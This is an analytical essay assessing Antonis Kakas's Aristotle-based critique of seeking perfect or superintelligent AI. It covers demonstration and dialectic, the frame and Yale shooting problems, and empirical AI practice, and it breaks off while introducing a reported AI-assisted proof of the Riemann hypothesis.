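# The pursuit of perfection and superintelligence in AI as a project of classical science, and its critics

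## What is a demonstrative science, and what would perfection in AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of intelligence and the attempt to build it into machines. Much of the work has modest aims, such as sorting post or translating a letter. Some researchers and companies want a machine whose answers are certain or the best possible, or one that outdoes people at nearly everything, which the field calls superintelligence. In *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, the computer scientist Antonis Kakas (2025) opposes this ambition and the ideal of knowledge he sees behind it. The Greek philosopher Aristotle set out that ideal in the fourth century BC and called it demonstration. Kakas calls modern science "classical science" insofar as it follows this ideal, and proposes a "dialectic science" that would draw on a different part of Aristotle's work.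 How far his criticism applies depends on what the ideal demanded and on what people mean when they call a machine perfect.

### Demonstration

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle says that we have scientific knowledge of a fact when we know its cause, know that this is its cause, and know that the fact could not be otherwise. A demonstration is an argument that gives this knowledge to anyone who grasps it. It takes the form of a syllogism, which in Aristotle's usage means any argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. The textbook pattern is "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C."

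A conclusion can follow necessarily from false premises. Kakas gives the example that if all bananas are four-legged and everything four-legged runs, then all bananas run. Kakas rightly counts this argument as valid, but it proves nothing about bananas. The logician John Corcoran explains in *Aristotle's Demonstrative Logic* that a demonstration is a deduction whose premises the reasoner knows to be true.

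Aristotle requires the premises of a demonstration to be true, primary and immediate, where the last two mean that no earlier proposition proves them. They must also be prior to the conclusion and better known than it, and they must state its cause. "Better known" here means better known in the order of nature, not more familiar to a beginner. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*, acquiring a science consists in changing what seems familiar until it matches that order. According to the entry, scholars dispute the meaning of every one of these conditions except truth.

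A short example of Aristotle's shows what the demand for a cause adds:

- Planets are close to us.
- Close bodies do not twinkle.
- So planets do not twinkle.

One can also reverse the argument: planets do not twinkle, whatever does not twinkle is close, so planets are close. Both versions are valid, and Aristotle took all the premises to be true. Only the version in the list is a demonstration in the full sense, because it derives the steady light from its cause, closeness. The reversed version establishes that planets are close but not why. Aristotle adds that the premise linking steady light to closeness comes from induction or sense perception, which leaves it open to counterexamples. Planets low in the sky do sometimes twinkle, and a single exception falsifies a premise that must always hold.

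Geometry suits the ideal much better, and the ideal probably came from there: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle and Mathematics* connects the theory with the mathematics that Plato's Academy taught. Aristotle's favourite example, as McKirahan (2011) calls it in *Aristotle and Maths*, is the theorem that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, or 180 degrees. It turns up at least thirty times in the surviving works, by the count in Mendell (2009), *Two Geometrical Examples From Aristotle's Metaphysics*. One standard proof goes like this. Take a triangle with corners A, B and C. Extend the side BC past C to a point D, and from C draw a line CE parallel to BA. Then:

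- angle ACE equals the angle at A, because they are alternate angles between parallel lines;
- angle ECD equals the angle at B, because they are corresponding angles;
- angles ACB, ACE and ECD together fill the straight line BCD, so they add up to two right angles.

The theorem follows from substituting the angles at A and B for their equals. The proof requires no measurement, and the result holds for every triangle, whether or not anyone draws it.

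For Aristotle, the proof must also be about triangles as such. Every isosceles triangle has the property, but not because it is isosceles. Aristotle insists that someone who proved the theorem separately for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles would still not know that the triangle as such has this property, even though the three proofs cover every triangle. A demonstration has to be at the right level of generality and leave out whatever the property doesn't depend on.

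Every proof needs premises, and the premises seem to need proofs of their own. Aristotle concludes that this chain stops at principles we know without proof, since nobody could reach the start of an endless chain, and a circular proof reduces to the claim that if A is true then A is true. He credits our knowledge of these principles to a capacity called *nous* (translated as "insight" or "intuition"), which develops out of perception, memory and repeated experience. Commentators disagree widely about how it develops, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

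All the certainty in the system depends on those principles, and even in geometry they turned out to be less secure than they looked. The triangle proof relies on Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Corcoran notes that in 1868 the mathematician Eugenio Beltrami proved that this postulate is independent of the other axioms, and therefore that geometries without it are consistent. In those geometries, the angles of a triangle do not add up to two right angles. The theorem still follows necessarily from Euclid's axioms, but mathematicians no longer believe that the axioms could not be otherwise.

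### Dialectic, and what holds for the most part

In *Topics*, Aristotle describes dialectical reasoning, which he considers a good form of reasoning alongside the demonstration used in geometry. It starts from *endoxa*, or credible opinions. These are opinions that everyone accepts, or most people, or philosophers (all of them, most of them, or the most eminent). Dialectic uses the same logic as demonstration. Only the standing of its premises differs, so a dialectician asks for them instead of laying them down as a demonstrator does.

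Aristotle's pupils seem to have practised formal debates in which one person defended a thesis and another asked yes-or-no questions, trying to collect answers that together contradicted it. Suppose the defender maintains that courage always benefits the brave. The questioner gets the defender to admit that some people have died because of their courage, and then that such a death did them no good. These admissions contradict the thesis, so the defender has to give up either the thesis or one of the admissions.

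The argument does not show which one to give up. A thesis also does not become true by surviving the questions, which is why Aristotle often insists that dialectic proves nothing. But he does use it to examine the first principles of a science. A science cannot demonstrate its own first principles, so anyone who wants to examine them has to work from credible opinions about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters have drawn on this passage to put dialectic at the centre of Aristotle's philosophical method, while others reject that reading.

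Scholars also disagree about what makes an opinion one of the *endoxa*. Terence Irwin takes them to be common beliefs and Jonathan Barnes translates the word as "reputable", while the encyclopedia's entry treats them as whatever a given type of opponent is likely to concede. The choice matters to anyone who wants to build a science on them, because the fact that reputable people hold an opinion is some evidence for it, while an opponent's willingness to grant it in debate is hardly any.

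Another class of premises falls between the necessary and the merely credible. For example, "wealth benefits its owner" is true in general but not always. Aristotle calls such statements true *hos epi to polu*, "for the most part", and they appear throughout his biology, ethics and rhetoric. He allows demonstrations to start from them, although they fit awkwardly with the definition of scientific knowledge as knowledge of what cannot be otherwise. Necessary premises lead to necessary conclusions, and general premises to general ones. He excludes only chance events from demonstration.

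This is false as a rule about majorities. All penguins are birds and most birds fly, but it does not follow that most penguins fly. When people reason from premises that have exceptions, they may have to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives, and logicians now call such reasoning defeasible. Kakas finds no comprehensive account of it in Aristotle. He also thinks that Aristotle probably never connected these premises with dialectical argument, a connection Kakas makes himself.

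Aristotle makes this point a general rule in *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his main work on how to live. An educated person, he says, looks for as much precision in each subject as the subject allows. Good things vary too much in their effects for exact rules, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has destroyed others, so a writer on ethics should be content to state the truth roughly and in outline. It is as foolish to demand strict proofs from an orator as to accept a merely plausible argument from a mathematician. Aristotle therefore did not recommend his demonstrative ideal for every subject, and a critic who objects to its spread into ethics or practical affairs can cite him in support.

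### What was demonstration for?

Historians dispute whether Aristotle meant demonstration as a way of finding things out. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who championed experiment, thought he did, and attacked it in the *Novum Organum* as a ruinous method of discovery. In 1969 Barnes argued that the theory described how to present and teach knowledge that scientists already had, and had never been a guide to research.

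*Episteme, demonstration, and explanation* (Salmieri, Bronstein and colleagues, 2013) returns to the debate. By Bronstein's account, most scholars now accept that demonstration was not a research tool, though few accept the claim about teaching, and Barnes later withdrew some of it. Bronstein thinks the majority has gone too far. Aristotle speaks of "learning by demonstration", and requires the learner to be more convinced of the principles than of anything else, which describes an expert, not a student. Bronstein argues that an expert who already knows the premises and the conclusion can still learn how they are connected. An astronomer may know that planets are close and that they do not twinkle, and only later see that the first fact explains the second.

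This reflects a disagreement about whether a demonstration certifies its conclusion or explains it. If it explains, one can know that the angles of a triangle make two right angles before having a demonstration, which then adds understanding. Salmieri finds that reading illuminating but incomplete, because Aristotle also says that the person who knows must be immovable in conviction. The explanatory reading is better supported than the popular picture of Aristotle suggests, and the planets example is hard to make sense of without it. But Aristotle does require certainty, and that part of the ideal bears most directly on talk of perfect machines.

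### Infallible, optimal and superhuman

Kakas complains of "market-driven rhetoric on super intelligence" that promises "perfect solutions". People do talk this way, but the phrase "perfect solutions" covers different goals, and a system can meet one but not another. Three terms help to separate these goals, and a drive across town illustrates all three.

A criterion is one respect in which a solution can be better or worse; for the drive, the criteria include time, cost and safety. A scalar objective is a single number that designers build or train a system to make as large as possible. A route planner might score each route by subtracting one point for every minute and two for every euro of toll. An idealisation is a deliberate simplification that leaves out factors known to be present, as when the planner gives each road a fixed travel time although traffic varies. Aristotle's geometer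 also idealises, by calling a drawn line straight and a foot long when it is neither. Aristotle replies to those who call this a falsehood that the geometer draws conclusions only from what the line stands for.

An infallible system never gives a wrong answer. This is the goal closest to demonstration. Computers seem well suited to it because their output is guaranteed to follow from the program and the input, but the output can still be wrong if the program or the input is. A payroll program with the wrong tax rate will get everyone's wages wrong even if it makes no mistake in the arithmetic. People can also fail at the reasoning itself, since, as Corcoran points out, nothing ensures that an attempt at deduction or intuition will succeed. An infallible machine could also be of little use. If it answered only when it had a proof, it could not forecast tomorrow's weather.

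An optimal system does as well as possible by a stated measure, which is compatible with being wrong a great deal. Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and that a system guesses heads with probability *p*. Its chance of being right on any toss is

0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*,

which is largest when *p* = 1. The best possible policy is to guess heads every time, and it fails on four tosses in ten. "Optimal" also means nothing until somebody has chosen the measure. Say that a toll road takes 30 minutes and costs 4 euros, while a free road takes 40 minutes. With two points lost per euro the toll road wins, at minus 38 against minus 40. With three points per euro it drops to minus 42 and the free road becomes the optimal choice, although nothing about either road has changed.

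A superhuman system does better than people, but this comparison sets no upper limit on performance. Chess programs beat every human player, yet nobody has shown that they find the best move in every position, and they lose to stronger programs. In noughts and crosses, a program can play optimally without being superhuman, because a careful adult can also play without ever losing.

Superintelligence is a kind of superhuman performance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the term, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify because it exceeds people in only one domain. The definition requires neither certainty nor the best possible result by any measure. A superintelligence could make mistakes every day, provided that people in its place would do much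 worse. Arguments that certainty is impossible in ethics or medicine therefore count against the hope of an infallible machine in those fields, but they don't make a superintelligent one any less likely.

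## What is the case against pursuing perfect or superintelligent AI?

Kakas doubts that anyone can build a perfect machine, but his main objection is that the pursuit itself does harm, even if it succeeded. People who want perfection have to choose something for the machine to be perfect at, and whatever they didn't choose suffers. He would prefer "co-intelligence", by which he means machines that support and extend human thinking. The term comes from the title of a 2024 book by Ethan Mollick.

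### The argument in steps

Kakas makes the argument in the course of a long discussion of history and philosophy and doesn't number its steps. In order, they are roughly these:

1. Intelligence has many sides, so an AI system has to meet several criteria, and some of them compete.
2. Science gets certain or optimal results only by idealising its problems.
3. Idealising a problem involves selecting some criteria as dominant and neglecting the rest.
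4. A solution that is optimal for the selected criteria may impose any cost, small or large, on the neglected ones.
5. People who pursue perfect or superintelligent AI are seeking certain or optimal results.
6. So their pursuit loses the balance among the criteria, whether or not they ever build such a machine.

The conclusion is stronger than the steps support. Kakas concludes that the balance "will be lost", but step 4 allows for the downside to be small. To justify his conclusion, he would have to show that the criteria conflict in the systems people build and that the downside is usually serious.

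Kakas takes his evidence for step 2 from physics. He says the laws of physics are exact only in an idealised world and are good approximations in the real one. For example, a schoolbook formula gives the time an object takes to fall from a height *h* as √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores the air, so it gives about two seconds from 20 metres for both a hammer and a sheet of paper. Kakas then imagines a harder problem, which he jokes even Newton would not have wanted to solve, in which the object must reach the ground in a reasonable time, with a reasonable amount of energy and without too much heat from friction.

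The example also exposes the weakest point in the argument, step 3. Air resistance is a cause, and leaving it out makes the prediction less accurate. Heat, in Kakas's harder problem, is a criterion for judging the result. The formula only makes a prediction, so any preference for speed over low heat has to come from the person using it. An engineer could add air resistance to the model and still care only about speed, or could use a crude model and weigh ten criteria. Kakas treats omitting a cause and omitting a criterion as the same thing. The two may well occur together in practice, but he needs to show that they do.

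He also argues that the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics shows that scientific theories aren't absolute. The principle doesn't support that conclusion. It limits how sharply a particle's position and momentum can both be defined, but physicists derive it as an exact result within the theory, so it doesn't imply that the theory is approximate.

Step 5 is doubtful for a different reason. Kakas treats "perfect reasoners" and superintelligence as the same goal, but on Bostrom's definition a superintelligence only has to far outperform people. The argument applies to superintelligence only if developers can't build it without maximizing one measure.

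### Three families of criteria

Kakas sorts the criteria for AI into three families and has coined names for two of them. *Efficacy* is how well a system does what the particular problem requires. *Cognicacy* is how well the people around the system can understand and use its solutions. *Ethicacy* is how closely the system keeps to human moral values. He says that none of the three may be treated as secondary, and that developers should design for all of them from the start instead of adding the last two at the end.

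The efficacy of a program that looks for cancer in medical scans depends on how many cancers it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Its cognicacy depends on whether a radiologist can see why it flagged a scan. Ethicacy would include whether it serves different groups of patients equally well. Suppose that 1,000 patients have cancer, 900 of them from a majority group and 100 from a minority. One version of the program finds 80 per cent of the cancers in each group, or 800 in all. A second version finds 90 per cent in the majority and 50 per cent in the minority, or 860 in all. Developers who count only the total will choose the second version, even though it misses 30 more cancers in the minority group.

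This is the kind of harm Kakas has in mind, and it can happen without anyone wishing the minority ill. But suppose a third version finds 92 per cent in the majority and 85 per cent in the minority, for a total of 913 (828 + 85). The same developers, still counting only the total, would choose this version, which is better for both groups than either of the others. Whether a neglected criterion suffers therefore depends on the available options as well as on what the designers maximise.

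Kakas calls each of the three a "measure", but he gives no scale for cognicacy or ethicacy and no rule for trading one off against another. He sensibly asks for solutions with reasonable guarantees on every dimension of interest. Most developers would probably say they already try to provide these, but people would disagree about what counts as reasonable.

Kakas is more definite about explanation, which he values because it serves several criteria at once. A system that can explain itself can ask for help, be held accountable for its decisions and get useful feedback. He argues that people affected by a decision must be able to contest both the decision and the explanation, so a plausible story after the fact is not enough. He therefore wants to build AI on dialectic argument, in which a conclusion stands only if its supporters can defend it against objections.

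### Pollution

Kakas uses "pollution" to mean harm to neglected criteria that builds up over time, whether to the natural environment or to what he calls our mental and social cosmos. For example, suppose a steel factory's managers consider only the cost of each tonne and save a little money by releasing waste into the river. Each day's waste does little damage, but after thirty years the accumulated damage has killed the fish.

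Refrigeration is a real example. Around 1930, manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons as coolants because, unlike older coolants, these gases did not catch fire or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that the gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The gases had met the chosen criteria very well but had done cumulative harm by another, as Kakas would expect. It's less clear that his remedy would have helped, because the engineers of 1930, however balanced their outlook, could not have weighed a danger that nobody knew about. Discovering that danger took ordinary chemistry, with its simplified models.

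Kakas expects the pollution to be worse in economics and politics than in the natural sciences. He complains that scholars in these fields add mathematics or statistics to their work for prestige, and that their results are certain only under the model's assumptions. If a government adopts such a result as policy, whatever the model left out can suffer. For example, a forecast of national income that ignores unpaid care could lead a government to move people out of that work, because the forecast wouldn't count the lost care. Kakas accepts these studies as long as they cover one component of a problem and somebody considers the whole.

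In *The pollution of AI*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Kakas warns that AI could pollute human thought. Using systems whose developers did not make accountable explanation a primary concern could nudge people towards superficial and therefore dogmatic thinking. Presumably this would happen gradually. Someone who gets an answer without reasons can accept or reject it but has no reasoning to examine, and a person who does this many times a day may lose the habit of examining answers. Researchers could test this psychological claim, but the argument from idealisation does not support it.

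### Aristotle's ethics as a model

Kakas draws his alternative from Aristotle's ethics. He says he isn't a scholar of Aristotle and is open to correction on details. He focuses on how the theory reaches decisions when many considerations conflict, and leaves aside which actions are virtuous. He finds four things in the theory that an AI developer could copy.

The first is a final goal that nobody tries to maximise. For Aristotle this goal is *eudaimonia*, usually translated "happiness" or "flourishing". Kakas argues that we can't simply choose the action that yields the most of it, because it has many components and their importance changes with the occasion. He adds that other needs sometimes take precedence, for example when our safety is at stake. The point about components is good, but the one about precedence fits Aristotle badly, because Aristotle holds that we do everything else for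 the sake of happiness. He could say that a woman running from a fire isn't putting safety above happiness, because she is protecting something her happiness depends on.

Kakas also takes from Aristotle the idea of the middle ground. He says that one finds a natural balance in a problem with many criteria by avoiding extreme values on each. Aristotle's doctrine applies more narrowly, to one quality at a time. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and rashness, which are too little and too much of the same thing. This doesn't show how to trade courage against generosity, or accuracy against fairness. Aristotle also says that some things, such as murder and theft, have no right amount. Similarly, no hospital wants a moderate number of missed cancers if it can have fewer without making anything else worse. Kakas also describes ethical behaviour as a fusion of *logos*, *pathos* and *ethos*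 (reason, emotion and character), but Aristotle presents these three in the *Rhetoric* as ways to persuade an audience.

The third borrowing is leniency, Aristotle's *epieikeia*, which many translators call "equity". Legislators write in general terms and can't foresee every case, so a judge sometimes has to correct the written law. Kakas stresses that leniency is part of justice itself and has nothing to do with pity. If a by-law bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance drives in to fetch someone who has collapsed, fining the driver would defeat the by-law's purpose. Aristotle compares leniency to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Kakas sees the same defeasible reasoning in the way people use everyday generalisations such as "birds fly". He concludes that AI systems need flexible norms that allow for exceptional cases.

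This is the most convincing part of his reading, but it supports a different conclusion from the one about balance. The ambulance example shows that rules have exceptions. Someone who put saving lives above everything else would also let the ambulance through, so the example doesn't show that no criterion should dominate.

Finally, Kakas draws on Aristotle's view that people become good through practice. He argues that a designer should start with something acceptable and keep improving it, instead of fixing the right principles at the outset. He cites the proverb that one swallow does not bring spring, which Aristotle uses to say that one good day doesn't make a happy life. Kakas thinks today's neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data, are a step in this direction. He would combine such training with explicit ethical guidance, and he objects mainly to the goal of perfection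 that often drives the work. But the contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because a system can improve by habit while also pursuing a maximum. Engineers usually train a network by adjusting it in many small steps, each meant to improve a single number.

### What Kakas concedes

Kakas's dialectic science includes classical science as a limiting case, for problems in which people can safely concentrate on a few criteria. He admits that a classical scientist solving a problem with many criteria would not find the dialectic aim very different. The classical scientist would ask how far to retreat from a perfect solution, and the dialectic scientist how far to improve an imperfect one. If both stop at the same design, the starting point matters little, and Kakas gives no example in which they would stop at different ones.

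His other concession is that safety is the dominant dimension in safety-critical systems, where the other criteria must be "plastic" enough to give way to it. He says the solution should guarantee safety absolutely, although even this guarantee holds only in an idealised setting that matches almost all real cases. Railway signalling follows a similar principle, since trains stop when a signal fails and passengers accept that some of these stops will be unnecessary.

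It is reasonable to let safety dominate, but then dominance isn't a fault in itself, and the critic has to say which criteria may dominate and when. An engineer could reply that finding cancers deserves the same status in a hospital as safety does on a railway. Kakas could answer that a criterion may dominate only while the others stay above some minimum. He doesn't state such a rule, but his demand for acceptable values on every consideration suggests one.

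### Turing on infallible machines

Kakas quotes Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded the theory of computation, to support the view that intelligence and perfection don't go together. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (1947), a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, this was the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Kakas takes the quoted sentence to mean that Turing, like Aristotle, found the problem too complex for a demonstrative science.

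The lecture doesn't support this. Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. Alonzo Church and Turing each proved a result of this kind in 1936, building on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof, although Turing doesn't name Gödel in this passage. Suppose a machine works through all possible proofs one after another. If the formula has a proof, the machine will eventually find it and answer "provable". If there is no proof, the search may go on for ever without an answer. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision in the end, so people have an ability that machines lack.

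Turing replied with a plea for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could let it sometimes give a wrong answer instead of none, for instance by guessing "unprovable" after searching for an hour. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we forgive them and give them another chance. The sentence about infallibility comes next, and Turing then adds that the theorems don't show how much intelligence a machine may display if nobody claims it is infallible.

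So Turing was defending intelligent machines against a supposed limit, and he set no upper bound on what a fallible machine could do. His remark counts against the hope that a machine could be both intelligent and never wrong, but it has no bearing on superintelligence. The passage also doesn't discuss balancing criteria.

Kakas could have found better support a page earlier, where Turing says that a victory at chess by a machine following fixed rules would not mean much, and adds, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." Turing later says that a machine needs contact with human beings to adapt to their standards. This is close to what Kakas says about habit and, to a lesser extent, to cognicacy.

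### Do language models reason by maximal probability?

In a footnote, Kakas applies his criticism to the inner workings of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He says that they follow "the strict reasoning of maximal probability", in which a conclusion is accepted only if it has the highest probability. He calls this a brittle form of demonstration because a tiny difference between two probabilities can determine the result.

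A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Suppose that after "For lunch I had" the model gives "soup" 40 per cent, "pasta" 39 per cent and "salad" 21 per cent. The operator chooses a separate rule for picking a word from these probabilities. One such rule, *greedy decoding*, always takes the most probable word, so the program writes "soup" every time. Kakas's description fits this case, in which the one-point difference between "soup" and "pasta" determines the choice.

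Chatbots commonly use *sampling* instead, which means that the program draws the next word at random according to the probabilities. It then writes "soup" about 40 times in a hundred and "pasta" about 39 times. Operators can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, *T*. The program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.1, "soup" rises to about 56 per cent and "pasta" to about 44 per cent, while "salad" almost disappears. The tiny difference between "soup" and "pasta" determines the word only as *T* approaches zero, where sampling turns into greedy decoding.

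Greedy decoding also does not reliably find the most probable text. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Two continuations are equally likely after A, but only one is possible after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a phrase with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, although the phrase that starts with B has probability 0.4.

A further mistake is to confuse a likely word with a justified conclusion. A model may give a high probability to a common mistake because many people have written it down. It may also write thousands of words of reasoning, and change course, before it states its answer. No single comparison of numbers during that process amounts to drawing the conclusion. The footnote fits simple classifiers much better, such as a program that labels each photograph with its highest-scoring category.

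Kakas's worry has a firmer basis in how models are trained. In the first stage, developers adjust a model to raise the probability it assigns to the words that come next in a huge body of text, which is a scalar objective. The footnote doesn't address whether optimizing a single number in training produces a single dominant criterion in the finished system.

### Premises that still need testing

The case against the pursuit of perfect or superintelligent AI rests on the following premises, none of which Kakas establishes:

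- AI developers follow the method he attributes to classical science, and when they simplify a problem they also drop criteria that matter.
- A perfect or superhuman system needs one dominant criterion, even when its designers care about several.
- Criteria that designers leave out usually get worse, and the harm accumulates.
- Superintelligence means a maximum on some single scale, so that pursuing it is a way of pursuing perfection.
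- A method that aims at balance and at "good enough" would protect the neglected criteria better than ordinary science and engineering do.

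## Does AI development follow the method of classical science?

Kakas's criticism applies only if AI developers work roughly as he thinks classical scientists do, looking for results that follow with certainty from a theory and simplifying the problem until such a theory fits. One school of AI researchers tried this, but at least one of its leading members had given up on it by the late 1980s. Today's leading systems come from a different tradition, in which engineers train a system, measure how well it does and adjust it, usually without a theory of why it works. These engineers also simplify, but in a different part of their work.

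### A logic of common sense

In 1958 John McCarthy, who had coined the name "artificial intelligence", proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and decide what to do by deduction. Given that a person is at a desk at home, wants to be at the airport, and there is a car at home, the program would use general rules about walking and driving to deduce that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport. Over the next thirty years a school of researchers tried to write down enough everyday knowledge, in a precise enough logic, for a machine to reason this way about almost anything.

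Classical logic soon proved awkward for the purpose. If someone paints a kitchen chair red, the chair is still in the kitchen afterwards, but this doesn't follow from a rule about what painting does to colour. The programmer would have to add that painting doesn't move a chair or change its weight, and do the same for every other action and every fact that action doesn't change. With 50 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, that could take nearly 5,000 extra rules. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

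A single rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them would be much shorter. But that rule has exceptions, so conclusions drawn from it are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion, so researchers designed new logics, called non-monotonic, in which it can. McCarthy's version, circumscription (1980), keeps exceptions to a minimum. The programmer writes that every fact persists through an action unless something abnormal happens to it. A conclusion then follows if it is true in every course of events that fits the premises and has no unnecessary abnormalities.

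Kakas describes this as giving up classical logic while still demanding demonstrative necessity, and he is right about these logics. Their conclusions could be withdrawn when the premises changed, but they still determined exactly what followed from any fixed set of premises.

### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University tried the new logics on a story with an obvious answer. A gun is unloaded and a man, usually called Fred, is alive. Someone loads the gun, waits a moment and then shoots at Fred. The theory has three rules:

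- Loading the gun makes it loaded.
- Shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him.
- Every fact persists through an action unless something abnormal happens to it.

People conclude that Fred dies. Circumscription doesn't, because two courses of events fit the rules equally well:

| Action | Expected course | Unwanted course |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded |
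| Shoot | Fred dies | Nothing changes |

Each course contains two changes. The first is the same in both, but the second differs, so the logic can't rule out either course for having an unnecessary abnormality. Only what is true in both courses follows from the logic, so it doesn't determine whether Fred survives. Hanks and McDermott found the same fault in the other leading logics, including one McDermott had helped invent.

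This problem arises because the logic minimises changes without taking their causes into account. It therefore allows the gun to unload itself for no reason, even though Fred's death has a cause in the bullet. Aristotle required a demonstration to state the cause, which would have ruled out the gun unloading itself.

One early repair was to prefer the course of events in which changes come as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred because it rules out the course in which the gun unloads, a change that comes before he would have died. It fails in Henry Kautz's example, in which someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. The rule implies that the thief took the car just before the owner returned.

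In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed a repair that returned to classical logic. For each fact, the programmer writes down everything that can change it. For example, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading, or the gun was already loaded and the action was neither unloading nor shooting. Waiting then can't unload the gun, and Fred's death follows by ordinary deduction. AI's break with classical logic was therefore less final than Kakas suggests. But Reiter called his method "a simple solution (sometimes)", and it works only in an idealised world where the programmer's list is complete. In real life a friend may have taken out the cartridge, or the cartridge may be damp, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an everyday action.

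### Neats and scruffies

McDermott drew a wider conclusion in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). Hayes had proposed that researchers first write down what people know about everyday things, such as liquids, and worry later about the programs that would use this knowledge. McDermott objected that nobody can tell whether a set of axioms captures what people know without seeing what follows from it, and logic by itself supplies only deductions. The plan could therefore work only if much of everyday thinking was deduction or close to it, which McDermott had once believed but no longer did. For example, a doctor who suspects measles after seeing a rash hasn't deduced that the patient has measles.

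Non-monotonic logic seemed to offer a way around the limits of deduction, but the Yale shooting problem persuaded Drew McDermott that it didn't. In the problem, a gun is loaded and, after a delay, fired at a man named Fred. Researchers already knew that Fred should die, and they were adjusting their logics until the logics gave that answer. A program that worked through the events in order would have reached it without these adjustments.

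The dispute was part of a longer quarrel between "neats", who wanted elegant theories with provable properties, and "scruffies", who built whatever seemed to work. The terms are usually credited to Roger Schank, whose group at Yale wrote programs that used stored scripts to follow stories about restaurants. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, associates the neats with logic and the scruffies with neural networks. That fits the present field better than the original quarrel, since Schank's scruffies also wrote their rules by hand. Correa da Silva's more useful point is that researchers can use either logic or numerical methods to explain intelligence, or merely to reproduce intelligent behaviour.

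Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, sided with the scruffies. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from our great diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle". Kakas would have done better to quote this than Turing's remark about infallible machines. But it also counts against his picture of the field, because one of the most prominent people in AI rejected the demonstrative ideal forty years ago.

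### Experiment in place of theory

By then, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had given a quite different account of what AI researchers do. They wrote in "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry" (1976) that "each new machine that is built is an experiment", and that its builders learn the result by watching the machine run. Their main thesis was that a system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. They treated this as a hypothesis that evidence could refute, and compared it with the germ theory of disease.

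Newell and Simon had been working this way for twenty years. In 1956 their Logic Theorist, written with Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Its proofs were valid deductions, but it found them with rules of thumb that often led nowhere. Kakas's history goes from classical logic through the non-monotonic logics to argumentation, and leaves out this experimental tradition.

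Newell and Simon also thought that experimenters in computing had an advantage because they could look inside a program to see why it behaved as it did. Developers of today's neural networks have mostly lost this advantage, because a network's behaviour depends on millions or even trillions of numbers set during training. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that they manage without it by using tests in place of theory. Aeronautical engineers use theory to predict how an aircraft will behave, then run tests to confirm the prediction. AI developers pick a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, then try many changes and keep the ones that raise the score. This is possible with software, but doctors couldn't improve a drug by trying thousands of variants on patients.

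Nguyen also notes that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, which makes the lack of theory surprising. A physicist's equations may misdescribe a falling stone, but a network is exactly what its mathematics and code define. It should therefore suit a demonstrative science as well as any object could. Yet its description is so complicated that researchers can prove little about how a large network will behave, and they usually find out by running it.

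The main exceptions are scaling laws, which relate a model's size, training data and computation to its error in predicting text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and training, the error falls in proportion to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is roughly the number of adjustable values in the model. Making the model ten times larger therefore cuts the error by about 16 per cent. Laboratories use such formulas to plan expensive training runs, but researchers got them by fitting curves to results and have since revised them. Like Aristotle's reversed argument about the planets, the formulas don't explain why the error falls.

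Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that AI is far from having a scientific theory. They blame the habit of correcting models' faults after training instead of asking how the faults arose, and compare the field with early aviation, when designers altered wings by trial and error. They want AI to follow science more closely, with researchers predicting how a model will turn out before they train it, whereas Kakas thinks AI follows classical science too closely.

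They aren't asking for demonstration either. Their standards come from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who thought a good theory should be accurate, consistent, broad, simple and fruitful, but didn't list certainty. So the first half of Kakas's account is mostly wrong about how people build AI now. It fits the logic-based school, whose failures he describes well, but that school didn't produce the systems behind the current talk of superintelligence.

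### A certain result from a fallible system

In November 2026 a system built by trial and measurement helped to produce a demonstration that Aristotle might have envied. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

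1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

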